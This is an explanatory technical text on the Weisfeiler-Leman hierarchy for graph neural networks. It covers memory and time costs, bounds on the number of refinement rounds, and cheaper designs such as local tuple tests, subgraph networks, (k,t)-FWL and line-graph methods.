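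For a fixed k, less is known about the complexity of deciding whether folklore k-WL identifies a graph G. For k = 1, a nearly linear-time algorithm tests whether colour refinement identifies G. For k ≥ 2, no polynomial-time algorithm for all graphs is known. The difficulty is that k-WL must distinguish G from every non-isomorphic graph of the same size. Showing that it fails to do so requires finding a graph H with the same colour counts and proving that H is not isomorphic to G. This places the problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one step above NP. As a lower bound, Lichter and colleagues show only that the problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time.

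By a theorem of Shrikhande, the rook's graph on any board larger than 4 × 4 is the only strongly regular graph with its parameters. Folklore 2-WL determines these parameters, so the 5 × 5 rook's graph has dimension 2. The 4 × 4 rook's graph has dimension 3, because the Shrikhande graph has the same parameters and level 3 is needed to count the 4-cliques that distinguish the two. An algorithm that decides whether a graph has dimension at most 2 would have to decide, for any strongly regular graph, whether a non-isomorphic graph has the same parameters. Lichter and colleagues consider that question far beyond current knowledge.

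They do give a polynomial-time algorithm, for each fixed k, that decides whether folklore k-WL identifies a given graph with at most five nodes of each colour. If it does not, the algorithm also constructs a non-isomorphic graph that the test cannot separate from the given one.

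## Counting the cost

Since the WL dimension of an input graph is hard to compute, a designer usually fixes one k for a whole dataset. Raising k by one multiplies the number of tuples by n, the number of nodes, so setting k one too high can make a network impossible to run.

### Memory and time per layer

A network modelled on the oblivious test stores one vector for each of the $n^k$ tuples. In each layer, a tuple receives n vectors for each of its k positions, counting its own, so one layer handles

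$$n^k\cdot kn = k\,n^{k+1}$$

messages. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking GNN Expressive Power from a Distributed Computational Model Perspective*, accordingly put the time per tuple at kwn, where w is the number of values in a message, plus the time for computing the new colour. The table assumes 64 features of four bytes each, or 256 bytes per tuple. A graph with 23 nodes is about the size of a small drug molecule without its hydrogen atoms.

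| Nodes | k | Tuples | Messages per layer | Memory for one layer's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1 | 23 | 529 | 5.9 KB |
| 23 | 2 | 529 | 24,334 | 135 KB |
| 23 | 3 | 12,167 | 839,523 | 3.1 MB |
| 23 | 4 | 279,841 | 25.7 million | 71.6 MB |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 25.6 KB |
| 100 | 2 | 10,000 | 2 million | 2.56 MB |
| 100 | 3 | 1 million | 300 million | 256 MB |
| 100 | 4 | 100 million | 40 billion | 25.6 GB |
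| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 256 KB |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 million | 2 billion | 256 MB |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 billion | 3 trillion | 256 GB |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 trillion | 4,000 trillion | 256 TB |

For k = 1 the formula counts a message between every two nodes. Ordinary message passing sends two per edge, which is far fewer in a sparse graph.

Memory use and computation depend on how a program handles the messages as well as on their number. For n = 100 and k = 3, a library that stores all 300 million messages before adding them needs 76.8 GB, while the tuples' own vectors take 256 MB. If the layer only sums the messages, the program can instead sum along each axis of the feature array, which takes just 3 million vector additions. Multiplying every tuple's vector by a single 64 × 64 weight matrix then takes more computation than all the sums, at about 4.1 billion multiplications.

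The shortcut doesn't work for attention, where each tuple weights its neighbours differently. Attention between all tuples, not just neighbours, takes even more computation because it requires $n^{2k}$ scores. With 100 nodes, that is 100 million scores per attention head for pairs and a trillion for triples.

The folklore form has the same distinguishing power as the oblivious form while using tuples one entry shorter. To match folklore 2-WL on a graph with 100 nodes, the oblivious form needs triples, which take 256 MB of memory and 300 million messages. The folklore form needs only pairs, which take 2.56 MB and require reading 2 million vectors. Shared sums narrow the gap in messages, but the oblivious network must still store 100 times as many vectors and apply its weights to each of them.

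### What training adds

When a network is only making predictions, the program can overwrite a layer's vectors once it has computed the next layer. During training it must keep them, because backpropagation works from the output back to the input and uses each layer's input to compute the gradient of that layer's weights. A network with five layers therefore needs at least six arrays, one for the initial vectors and one for each layer's output. For n = 100 and k = 3, these take 1.5 GB for one graph and 49 GB for a batch of 32. Hidden layers inside the perceptrons add more arrays of similar size.

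A network built on matrix products, such as the PPGN, also has to store both factors of every product. If W = PQ and G is the gradient with respect to W, the gradients for the factors are $GQ^\top$ and $P^\top G$. The backward pass computes two matrix products for each one in the forward pass, so a training step takes about three times as much computation as a prediction. Storing the Edge Transformer's $n^3$ attention weights for the backward pass takes 4 MB per head per layer at n = 100, and 4 GB at n = 1,000.

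The trained weights usually take little space because their number doesn't depend on n. A simple layer on triples has four 64 × 64 matrices, or 16,384 weights. Invariant graph networks are the exception. At k = 4, each layer has 4,140 such matrices, or about 17 million weights.

A program can save memory by discarding some arrays and recomputing them during the backward pass, but this takes extra time. The program then holds fewer layers at once, but each layer stays the same size, so a layer for triples on 1,000 nodes still needs 256 GB.

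### How many rounds the test can take

If each layer simulates one round of the test, the network needs at most as many layers as the test takes rounds to stabilise. Every round before that adds at least one colour, so on a graph with $n$ nodes, a test on $k$-tuples stabilises within $n^k - 1$ rounds. This bound is tight for colour refinement, because some graphs take $n - 1$ rounds.

For pairs, the simple bound is far too high. *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in O(n) Rounds* (Döring and Neuen, September 2026) proves that folklore 2-WL stops within 5(n − 1) rounds. On 100 nodes, this lowers the bound from 9,999 rounds to 495. The best earlier bound, from 2019, was of order n log n. Martin Fürer showed in 2001 that some graphs need a number of rounds proportional to n, so only the constant factor is still open.

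Comparing two graphs can take one more round than reaching a stable colouring of each. In colour refinement, for example, a graph whose nodes all have degree 2 and a graph whose nodes all have degree 3 are both stable from the start, but their colours differ only after one round. The linear bound also covers the oblivious test on triples, whose colours correspond round by round to the folklore colours of pairs.

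#### The proof for pairs

The proof represents each colour by the 0/1 matrix that marks its pairs, and uses the space of all weighted sums of these matrices. Each round enlarges this space, and the new space contains every product of two matrices from the old one. After r more rounds, it therefore contains all products of up to $2^r$ of the current matrices. If products of the current matrices can generate every n × n matrix, then by a theorem of Azaria Paz, products of at most $n^2/2$ factors are enough, so the process ends after about 2 log n further rounds.

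Before that point, the matrices generate a smaller algebra, which consists of block-diagonal matrices after a change of basis. The sizes of its distinct blocks add up to at most n, and induction bounds the number of rounds for each block. Allowing 2 log n rounds every time blocks merge would give only the old bound of order n log n. Döring and Neuen remove the logarithmic factor by treating a block of size β > n/2 separately. Such a block already contains all β × β matrices, so the number of remaining rounds depends on log(n − β) instead of log n. The resulting recursion gives a bound of 5(n − 1). ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found initial proofs of two of the lemmas, the one that splits the count between blocks and the one for a large block.

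#### Longer tuples

For k ≥ 3, the proof fixes the first k − 2 entries of a tuple and looks at the colours of the last two. Each choice of fixed entries gives a sequence of colourings of pairs, which can change at most 5(n − 1) times. Adding up the choices, and allowing for rounds in which none of these colourings changes, gives the bound

$$3n^{k-2}+5(n-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-2}\binom{n}{j}$$

for n > k. The sum counts sets of fixed entries instead of ordered lists, because rearranging the fixed entries doesn't affect when a colouring changes. In the table, the last two columns give the growth with n for fixed k.

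| k (folklore) | Upper bound for 100 nodes | Growth of the upper bound | Growth of the best lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 495 | $n$ | $n$ |
| 3 | 49,800 | $n^2$ | $n^{3/2}$ |
| 4 | 2,529,750 | $n^3$ | $n^2$ |

For general k, the upper bound is of order $n^{k-1}/(k-2)! + n^{k-2}$ and the lower bound is of order $n^{k/2}$, so the gap widens with k. The earlier upper bound was of order $k\,n^{k-1}\log n$. Lowering the upper bound to close the gap will take a new idea, because some sequences of colourings have length $n^{k-1}$, up to a factor that depends only on k, and satisfy every property used in the proof. No graph is known to produce such a sequence.

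#### Rounds in practice

Networks rarely need depths near these bounds. Grohe (2020), in *word2vec, node2vec, graph2vec, X2vec*, reports that five rounds of colour refinement work well for graph kernels, which compare graphs by their colour counts. Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test*, found that colour refinement stabilised within five rounds on all their test graphs, which included random graphs and a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. Theory also supports shallow networks for planar graphs and graphs of bounded treewidth, because for some fixed k the k-Weisfeiler-Leman test identifies each of these graphs in O(log n) rounds.

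Where depth does matter, the test takes much less computation than the network. A full run of folklore k-WL takes only a logarithmic factor more time than a single round, because a good implementation revisits only the tuples that a newly split colour affects, while a network recomputes every tuple in every layer. The test is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know whether a given level separates the graphs in a dataset.

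### The price of a matrix product

The PPGN multiplies two n × n matrices per feature channel. The ordinary method computes each of the $n^2$ entries as a sum of n products, so it takes $n^3$ multiplications. With 64 channels, that is 64 million multiplications for a graph with 100 nodes and 64 billion for one with 1,000.

On small graphs, the block's three perceptrons take more computation than its matrix products. If each perceptron is a single 64 × 64 matrix, the three together take $3\cdot 64^2\cdot n^2$ multiplications, or 123 million for 100 nodes. The matrix products take more only above 192 nodes. For molecules, a faster matrix multiplication routine would therefore save little time.

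Faster methods exist in theory. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power such that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about $n^\omega$ arithmetic operations for large n. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is below 3, with a method that needs about $n^{2.81}$ operations, and by 2024 the best upper bound on ω was about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean. OpenAI had released the upper bound in October, and several mathematicians have since proved that bound in other ways. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

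An exponent of at least 9/4 rules out a layer that computes general matrix products in time proportional to $n^2$, the number of pairs it stores. OpenAI also states that, for every n ≥ 2, any arithmetic circuit for the product needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For 1,000 nodes, this would be at least 2.8 million per channel, compared with a billion for the ordinary method. The Lean formalisation covers the exponent but not this exact bound.

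Implementations will nevertheless stay cubic. Maier points out that the result concerns operation counts for very large matrices and does not change practical computing. The Edge Transformer also could not use the faster methods directly, because its attention weight depends on u, w and v together, so its sum over w is not an ordinary matrix product.

### Width and depth for one round

The count so far assumes that one layer can carry out one round with vectors of moderate length. Cui and colleagues question this assumption for colour refinement. In their strict definition of the task, each node starts with a colour from a list whose length is polynomial in n, and must end with a new colour from the same list. Two nodes must get the same new colour exactly when they have the same old colour and their neighbours have the same multiset of old colours.

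Suppose a message-passing network does this without preprocessing the graph and without any chance of error. Let D be the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two nodes, and let m be the number of edges. Each message consists of w numbers of order log n bits. In the worst case, the network needs a depth of

$$d=\Omega\left(D+\frac{m}{w\log n}\right)$$

provided w grows more slowly than n / log n. With a million nodes, ten million edges and w = 64, the second term comes to about 7,800 layers for a single round, up to a constant factor.

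The proof uses the network to compare two strings of m bits, one held by Alice and the other by Bob. Each of them builds half of a graph. Each half contains about m/n hubs and, for every j from 1 to n, two nodes $u_j$ and $v_j$, each with its own colour. Every bit corresponds to one hub and one j. Alice joins the hub to $u_j$ if her bit is 0 and to $v_j$ if it is 1, and Bob does the same with his string. After one round, all of Alice's hubs match Bob's in colour exactly when the two strings are equal. To compare the strings with certainty, Alice and Bob must exchange a number of bits proportional to m, but the two halves are connected by a single edge that carries only about w log n bits per layer. Replacing this edge with a long path gives the term D.

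A construction with depth of order D + m/w matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. The network sends all neighbourhoods to one node, which sorts them and sends back each one's rank as the new colour. The hard part is thus giving the new colours short names that are consistent across nodes. The Graph Isomorphism Network avoids this by never renaming colours. Its proof does not contradict the lower bound, because it allows the numbers that represent colours to grow to about m bits.

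Adding connections during preprocessing also removes the bottleneck. Cui and colleagues need a depth of order Δ/w, where Δ is the largest degree, if they join one extra node to all the others, though that node then does almost all the computing. Tuple product graphs have no such bottleneck, because any two k-tuples are at most k steps apart and many routes connect them. The lower bound for general graphs therefore does not show that message passing on tuples needs great depth.

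Randomness weakens the bound even on the original graph. If Alice and Bob share random bits and accept an error probability of 1/3, they can compare strings of any length by exchanging a constant number of bits. Aamand and colleagues use randomness to simulate each round in one message-passing step with O(log n)-bit messages. The update network in each step has poly(log n) weights, and the error probability is at most 1/poly(n).

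Their construction gives each colour a string of random-looking bits, and each node adds up its neighbours' strings position by position. If two nodes have different multisets of neighbours' colours, their sums differ at any one position with probability at least about 1/2, so a string of order log n bits makes an accidental match very unlikely. The update network multiplies the sums by random weights, takes the remainder modulo a prime, and uses the result as the number of the new colour. It computes that colour's bits with a pseudorandom generator instead of storing a table of all strings. All nodes use the same random weights, so renumbering the nodes does not affect the result, as it can with random initial features.

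Messages cannot be much shorter than this. In a graph of separate stars of many different sizes, the size of each star has to reach its leaves within two rounds, which requires some message to contain on the order of log n bits, even if the network uses randomness.

In 2022, Aamand and colleagues simulated the construction without training a network. On sparse random graphs, messages of about 3 log n bits reproduced every round of colour refinement in at least 70% of runs. On the citation network, 35-bit messages did so in all 30 runs. If about 3 log n bits were also enough for triples on a graph with 100 nodes, where the product graph has a million nodes, each triple would need at most about 60 bits, whereas 64 four-byte features take up 2,048 bits. Shorter vectors could therefore cut memory use by a factor of about 30, while going from triples to pairs cuts it by a factor of 100.

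## Making the product graph smaller

The tuple product graph takes a lot of memory and computation because it has $n^k$ nodes, each with n − 1 neighbours in every position. More efficient designs leave out some edges, some tuples, or both. Leaving out edges doesn't reduce the number of stored vectors, but it can reduce computation and make the test stronger.

### Replacing a node only by its neighbours

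In the oblivious test, any node of the graph may replace an entry of a tuple. Morris, Rattan and Mutzel (2019), in *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse*, allow only nodes adjacent to the old entry:

$$c^{(t+1)}(\mathbf v)=\left(c^{(t)}(\mathbf v),\ \lbrace\lbrace c^{(t)}(\mathbf v[w/1]) : w\in N(v_1)\rbrace\rbrace,\ \ldots,\ \lbrace\lbrace c^{(t)}(\mathbf v[w/k]) : w\in N(v_k)\rbrace\rbrace\right)$$

This local test is colour refinement on the Cartesian power of the input graph G, with atomic types as starting colours and edges labelled by position. The operator for label i is

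$$B_i = I\otimes\cdots\otimes I\otimes \underbrace{A}_{\text{place } i}\otimes I\otimes\cdots\otimes I$$

where A is the adjacency matrix of G. If G has m edges, a layer sends $2k\,n^{k-1}m$ messages instead of $k\,n^{k+1}$.

On a triangle-free graph with 100 nodes, all of degree 3, the local test for k = 3 sends 9 million messages instead of 300 million, but it still stores a vector for each of the million triples. A layer that only adds up its messages is no faster with local neighbours, because the global sums along the axes take just 3 million vector additions. Using local neighbours does save time when a layer uses attention or when its messages depend on both the sender and the receiver. In 2020 experiments with pairs of atoms from the ZINC collection of molecules, networks with global neighbours took 2.2 to 2.5 times as long as the local network, while ordinary message passing took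 a fifth of the local network's time.

The local test on pairs separates the 6-cycle from the two triangles, which the oblivious test on pairs never does. Suppose u and v are adjacent. The local test replaces u by each of its two neighbours, one of which is v. Replacing u by v gives a pair of equal nodes in both graphs. Replacing u by its other neighbour gives an adjacent pair in a triangle and a non-adjacent pair in the 6-cycle. The local edges depend on the structure of G, unlike the global edges, which are the same for every graph with n nodes.

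#### The marker for global counts

Morris, Rattan and Mutzel also study a global test that records whether each replacement node is adjacent to the old entry. For every k ≥ 2, this flagged test is strictly stronger than oblivious k-WL. They obtain the same power from local neighbours by attaching a marker to each message. If **x** is a local neighbour of **v** in position i, its marker is

$$\#_i(\mathbf v,\mathbf x)=\left|\lbrace w\in V : c(\mathbf v[w/i])=c(\mathbf x)\rbrace\right|$$

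The marker counts all replacements in position i, local or global, that have the same colour as **x**. For k = 1, the local test is colour refinement, which gives the nodes of a 5-cycle and a 6-cycle the same colour. The marker is 5 for nodes in the 5-cycle and 6 for nodes in the 6-cycle, so it separates them in one round.

On connected graphs, the local test with markers is exactly as powerful as the flagged global test. This is because a path leads from $v_i$ to every other node, so a chain of local replacements leads from **v** to every tuple that differs from it only in position i. After enough rounds, the colour of **v** depends on all the colours among these tuples, and the markers provide the number of times each colour occurs. The same result holds for disconnected graphs if we add one specially labelled node and join it to all the others.

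Markers are awkward in a network because they count exact matches between vectors. Morris and colleagues left them out of their neural experiments, since they would have had to compute the counts beforehand. A simpler way to get the power of the flagged test is to use local and global sums in the same layer:

$$H^{(t+1)}=\sigma\left(H^{(t)}W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(B_iH^{(t)}W_i+A_iH^{(t)}U_i\right)\right)$$

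Here $A_i$ is the global operator for position i, and $W_i$ and $U_i$ are separate weight matrices. Subtracting the multiset of local replacements from the multiset of all replacements leaves the non-adjacent replacements, so the two multisets carry the same information as the flags. With suitable encodings, this takes about 12 million vector additions for triples on the 100-node graph.

A network that only has to separate whole graphs needs neither addition. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2024) proved in *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* that for every k ≥ 2 the plain local test is strictly stronger than oblivious k-WL and strictly weaker than folklore k-WL. The flags and markers cannot make it stronger than folklore k-WL, because a formula for the flagged test needs only k + 1 index names, one for each entry of the tuple and one for w.

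### Keeping fewer tuples

The local test still needs $n^k$ vectors. The set-based $k$-GNN of Morris and colleagues uses sets of $k$ nodes instead of tuples, which reduces this number by about a factor of $k!$. In its local version, two sets are neighbours if they differ in one node and the two nodes that differ are adjacent. The survey by Morris and colleagues describes a hierarchical version that starts each set with its isomorphism type and with features learned by a network on sets of $k-1$ nodes. The 1-2-3-GNN chains networks on single nodes, pairs and triples in this way.

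The local test on tuples is provably stronger than the local set version, which Jegelka also describes as weaker. The local set version can still separate some graphs that the global set version cannot. For k = 2, it separates two triangles from a 6-cycle. An adjacent pair has two local neighbours in each graph, and these are adjacent pairs in the triangles but non-adjacent pairs in the 6-cycle. The global version on sets of two cannot separate these graphs because it has at most the power of colour refinement.

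One can also drop sets whose nodes lie far apart. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending the Design Space of Graph Neural Networks by Rethinking Folklore Weisfeiler-Lehman*, mention KC-SetGNN, a network that keeps only connected sets. On the 100-node graph, it keeps 300 of the 161,700 sets of three nodes, since each connected set consists of a node and two of its three neighbours.

*SpeqNets* (Morris, Rattan and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to a family of tests with two parameters, k and s. The (k, s) test keeps a k-tuple only if its nodes induce a subgraph with at most s connected components. It then applies the local update, ignoring replacements that lead to a dropped tuple, so it passes messages on only part of the Cartesian power. For fixed k and s, the running time on graphs of bounded degree is about $n^s$ instead of $n^k$, up to logarithmic factors. With k = 3 and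 s = 1, the test keeps 2,800 of the 100-node graph's million triples, including those that repeat a node.

The (k, 1) test becomes strictly stronger as k grows. Allowing two components makes it stronger again, and for k ≥ 3, keeping all tuples is strictly stronger than allowing only two components. For example, the test with k = 2 can separate an 8-cycle from two 4-cycles when s = 2, but not when s = 1. With s = 1, it colours only equal and adjacent pairs, and no replacement in either graph leads from one adjacent pair to another. With s = 2, it also colours non-adjacent pairs. Local replacements can make any two nodes of the 8-cycle adjacent, but never two nodes in different 4-cycles, so the graphs get different colours.

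The same paper proves the strictness with pairs of connected graphs. For k = 3, the pair is the carbon skeletons of decalin and bicyclopentyl, which the (4, 1) test can tell apart but the (3, 1) test cannot. Bicyclopentyl has five-membered rings, so four consecutive nodes in a ring stay connected when an end node moves to its neighbor, the fifth node. In decalin, whose rings have six members, moving an end node to a neighbor outside the tuple always disconnects it.

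For this task, though, the local test on all pairs already separates the molecules, and each skeleton has only 100 pairs, compared with 1,148 connected 4-tuples. Large graphs of bounded degree have fewer connected tuples than pairs, because the number of connected tuples grows in proportion to n while the number of pairs grows as n².

### Marking one node at a time

Subgraph networks use a similar construction. The version with node marking makes n copies of the graph, marks a different node in each copy, runs message passing on every copy and combines the results. Each pair (s, v) has a vector that represents node v in the copy where s is marked. If the copies don't exchange messages, a layer stores n² vectors and sends 2nm messages, or 10,000 vectors and 30,000 messages on the 100-node graph.

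The mark breaks the symmetry that prevents colour refinement from telling the 6-cycle and the two triangles apart. In round 1, both neighbours of the marked node get the same new colour in either graph. These neighbours are adjacent to each other in the triangle but not in the 6-cycle, so the graphs get different colours in round 2.

Exchange between copies makes the network stronger. Bar-Shalom, Bevilacqua and Maron (2024), in *Subgraphormer*, start from an update in which (s, v) receives four things:

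$$h_{s,v}^{(t+1)}=f\left(h_{s,v}^{(t)},\ h_{v,v}^{(t)},\ \lbrace\lbrace h_{s,v'}^{(t)}:v'\in N(v)\rbrace\rbrace,\ \lbrace\lbrace h_{s',v}^{(t)}:s'\in N(s)\rbrace\rbrace\right)$$

The messages from (s, v′) stay within one copy, and their adjacency matrix is I ⊗ A. The messages from (s′, v) connect copies whose marked nodes are adjacent, and their matrix is A ⊗ I. Together they give

$$A\otimes I+I\otimes A$$

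which is the adjacency matrix of the Cartesian square of G. Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that standard layers with a separate weight matrix for each edge type can carry out the full update, given extra one-way edges from (v, v) to (s, v).

The local test on pairs collects these same two multisets. The subgraph network starts with less information, since its mark shows whether s = v but not whether s and v are adjacent. It learns adjacency after one round, because (s, v) receives a message from the marked node (s, s) exactly when s and v are adjacent.

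This view also makes positional encodings easy to compute. If x and y are eigenvectors of the Laplacian of G with eigenvalues λ and μ, then x ⊗ y is an eigenvector of the Laplacian of the Cartesian square, with eigenvalue λ + μ. A program can therefore compute encodings for all n² pairs from the eigenvectors of G, which has only n nodes. Some of the resulting power may come from the encodings, as with other transformers on graphs.

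Subgraph networks with one marked node are less powerful than folklore 2-WL. *A Complete Expressiveness Hierarchy for Subgraph GNNs via Subgraph Weisfeiler-Lehman Tests* (2023) sorts them into six classes of strictly increasing power and proves that even the strongest class is weaker than folklore 2-WL. The update above belongs to that class. Its formula uses only three index names, s, v and one for the neighbour, which confirms that it is at most as powerful as folklore 2-WL. Unlike the folklore rule, it never combines the two messages for the same third node.

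#### Fewer copies through coarsening

On large graphs, even n² vectors are too many. *A Flexible, Equivariant Framework for Subgraph GNNs* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2024) divides the nodes into T clusters and makes one copy of G per cluster instead of one per node. Two clusters are adjacent if some edge of G runs between them. The new product graph is the Cartesian product of this coarse graph with G, and it has Tn nodes. With ten clusters, the 100-node graph needs 1,000 vectors instead of 10,000.

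In the running example, suppose the clustering splits one graph into its two triangles and the 6-cycle into two arcs of three consecutive nodes. Each copy marks the three nodes of one cluster. In the triangles, marked nodes have only marked neighbours, but in the 6-cycle each end of the marked arc has an unmarked neighbour. One round therefore separates the graphs using 12 vectors per graph, compared with 36 for the full set of copies.

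The remaining expressive power depends on the clusters. A single cluster marks every node, which makes the network no more powerful than ordinary message passing, while n clusters restore the full Cartesian square. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compare four ways of marking nodes. All four are equally powerful when each cluster contains one node, but when clusters contain several, the scheme that uses shortest-path distances is the strongest. They find the clusters by spectral clustering, which uses eigenvectors of the graph. Spectral clustering may have to break ties between equally good clusterings, so an implementer should check that renumbering the nodes does not change the output.

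The alternative is to keep a sample of the original copies. In the 2024 comparison, methods that learn which copies to keep needed 1,000 to 4,000 passes through a set of 12,000 molecules, while the best subgraph networks without learned selection needed about 400. The learned methods also worked only when they kept very few copies.

### Which patterns the cheaper tests can count

All the tests on pairs lie between colour refinement and folklore 2-WL, so their place in the WL hierarchy alone does not help to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues compare them by the patterns whose homomorphisms into a graph they can count. This extends the theorem that folklore k-WL can count homomorphisms from patterns of treewidth at most k.

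They describe a pattern by building it from paths, called ears. The first ear of a connected pattern is any path. Each later ear has one or both ends on an earlier ear and otherwise consists of new nodes. If both ends lie on the earlier ear, they mark off a stretch of it. The tests differ in how the stretches on the same ear may overlap:

| Test | Connected patterns it counts | A pattern the previous test misses |
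|---|---|---|
| colour refinement | trees | |
| marked copies without exchange | graphs that become a forest after deleting one node | a triangle |
| local test on pairs | each stretch contains the stretches of all earlier ears | two triangles joined by an edge |
| local folklore test on pairs | as above, except that stretches of one edge may lie anywhere | a triangle with another triangle on each side |
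| folklore 2-WL | any two stretches are nested or have no edge in common | three 4-cycles joined in a ring at opposite corners |

The local folklore test applies the folklore rule to a pair (u, v) but restricts w to neighbours of u or v. Like the plain local test, it needs a number of operations per layer proportional to nm, while folklore 2-WL needs a number proportional to n³. For tuples of length k, these counts are $\Theta(n^{k-1}m)$ and $\Theta(n^{k+1})$, where Θ hides constant factors. On the 100-node graph, the local tests on pairs send at most 60,000 messages, while folklore 2-WL combines the colours for a million choices of u, v and w.

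The patterns explain a difference in cycle counting that matters for molecules. All four tests listed below colour refinement in the table can count cycles with up to seven nodes in the whole graph. For cycles through a given node, however, marked copies without exchange can count only those with three or four nodes, while the other three tests can count those with up to seven. The same limits apply to cycles through a given edge.

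If the copies do not exchange messages, the network cannot count the 5-cycles through a marked node s. The homomorphic images of a 5-cycle through s include a triangle joined to s by an edge, because a walk can go from s to the triangle, around it and back to s in five steps. Deleting s leaves the triangle, so the remaining pattern is not a forest. For a count over the whole graph, the deleted node can be any node of the pattern, and deleting one in the triangle leaves a forest. A network that predicts which atoms lie in five- or six-membered rings should therefore let the copies exchange messages, which only doubles the number of messages.

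Marking more nodes in each copy also lets the network count more patterns. With two marked nodes, it counts patterns that become forests after deleting at most two nodes. These include the 4-clique, which folklore 2-WL cannot count. But the network cannot count some patterns of treewidth 2, which folklore 2-WL can, so neither test is stronger than the other. The network needs n³ vectors and 2n²m messages, or a million vectors and 3 million messages on the 100-node graph. The local test on triples uses the same storage and is strictly stronger.

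### Combining more nodes in one update

A test can also gain power without storing longer tuples by doing more computation in each update. The folklore rule already does this by combining a pair (u, v) with a third node w. Feng and colleagues generalise it to (k, t)-FWL, which colours k-tuples but combines each one with t further nodes at a time.

For k = t = 2, the update of $(v_1, v_2)$ runs over all pairs $(w_1, w_2)$ and, for each one, collects the current colours of six pairs together: $(v_1, v_2)$, $(w_1, w_2)$, and the four pairs that result from replacing one entry of $(v_1, v_2)$ with $w_1$ or $w_2$.

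In round 1, these six colours show every edge among the four nodes. The test therefore finds 4-cliques and separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph in one round. It colours 256 pairs, while folklore 3-WL has to colour 4,096 triples.

For fixed k, (k, t)-FWL becomes strictly more powerful as t grows. (k, 1)-FWL is folklore k-WL, and (k, t)-FWL is at most as powerful as oblivious (k + t)-WL. If t is at least n − k, the test distinguishes all non-isomorphic graphs with up to n nodes. Pairs are therefore enough to match the power of any level of the WL hierarchy, using memory of order n².

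(2, 2)-FWL stores fewer vectors than folklore 3-WL but takes the same order of time, $n^4$, because each round of $(k, t)$-FWL goes through $n^{k+t}$ combinations. On the 100-node graph, it stores 10,000 vectors instead of a million but still goes through 100 million combinations each round.

To reduce the time, Feng and colleagues restrict the new nodes to a smaller set. Any rule for choosing this set works if it picks the corresponding nodes after the graph is renumbered, such as "all neighbours of $v_1$" or "all nodes on shortest paths between $v_1$ and $v_2$". Their main example, N²-FWL, chooses $w_1$ from $v_2$ and its neighbours and $w_2$ from $v_1$ and its neighbours. It can also require both nodes to lie within h steps of $v_1$ and of $v_2$. Without this distance limit, one round goes through (n + 2m)² combinations, which is 160,000 for the 100-node graph.

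When h is large enough, N²-FWL is stronger than the local folklore test on pairs. Feng and colleagues also prove that it is "no less powerful" than oblivious 3-WL, which has the power of folklore 2-WL. By this they mean that N²-FWL separates some pairs of graphs that folklore 2-WL misses; the result doesn't establish that it separates every pair folklore 2-WL does. N²-FWL can count all connected patterns with four nodes, including the 4-clique. They prove that it can also count cycles with up to six nodes, and the later result on local folklore tests extends this to seven.

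The amount of computation rises quickly as the graph gets denser. In a complete graph, N²-FWL goes through all n⁴ combinations, and a program that processes them in parallel may run out of memory. Feng and colleagues also report that the network is hard to optimise, so a trained network may be less powerful than the test.

### Colouring edges instead of pairs of nodes

In a sparse graph, most pairs of nodes are not adjacent, so the edges are a smaller set to work with than all pairs. Two recent methods work with the edges through the line graph, whose nodes are the edges of G, but they differ greatly in expressive power.

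#### Line graphs of neighbourhoods

Du, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LGAN*, build a small line graph around each node t. They take t, its neighbours and all edges among these nodes. For each such edge, they combine the vectors of its two ends with a symmetric function, and they then aggregate the edges at t separately from the edges between neighbours of t:

$$h_t^{(l)}=\phi\left(\mathrm{AGG}_1\lbrace\lbrace h_{tp}^{(l-1)}\rbrace\rbrace,\ \mathrm{AGG}_2\lbrace\lbrace h_{pq}^{(l-1)}\rbrace\rbrace\right)$$

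Here p is any neighbour of t in the first multiset, and p and q are adjacent neighbours of t in the second. The network stores only one vector per node between layers, and a layer takes time $O(m+\sum_v d_v^2)$, where $d_v$ is the degree of v. On graphs of bounded degree, this time is proportional to n.

The second multiset detects triangles, so the network separates the two triangles from the 6-cycle in one layer. Du and colleagues prove that the network is more powerful than the set-based 2-WL test, provided that the functions are injective and every neighbourhood contains an edge. But that test is at most as powerful as colour refinement, so the result does not show that the network is more powerful than folklore 2-WL. They describe the network as a local version of the folklore test but do not prove that the two are equally powerful.

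In a graph without triangles, the second multiset is always empty, so the layer uses only the vectors of a node and its neighbours. On such graphs, the network has at most the power of colour refinement. It therefore cannot separate an 8-cycle from two 4-cycles, or decalin from bicyclopentyl, although folklore 2-WL separates both pairs.

An implementer should also use the variant that adds the target's own previous vector. The basic layer combines the two ends of an edge symmetrically, so it can fail to distinguish a node's own colour from its neighbour's. The Graph Isomorphism Network solves the same problem with the factor 1 + ε.

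#### The folklore test on pairs of edges

Yang applies the full test to the line graph of the whole input. A program doesn't have to build the line graph, since it can check from a list of endpoints whether two edges are equal, share an endpoint or are disjoint.

Hassler Whitney proved that two connected graphs with isomorphic line graphs are themselves isomorphic, unless one is a triangle and the other is a star with three edges. Both of these have a triangle as their line graph. They are the carbon skeletons of cyclopropane and isobutane, so a network that receives only the unlabelled line graph cannot distinguish the two molecules. Adding the number of nodes in the original graph as an input would separate them.

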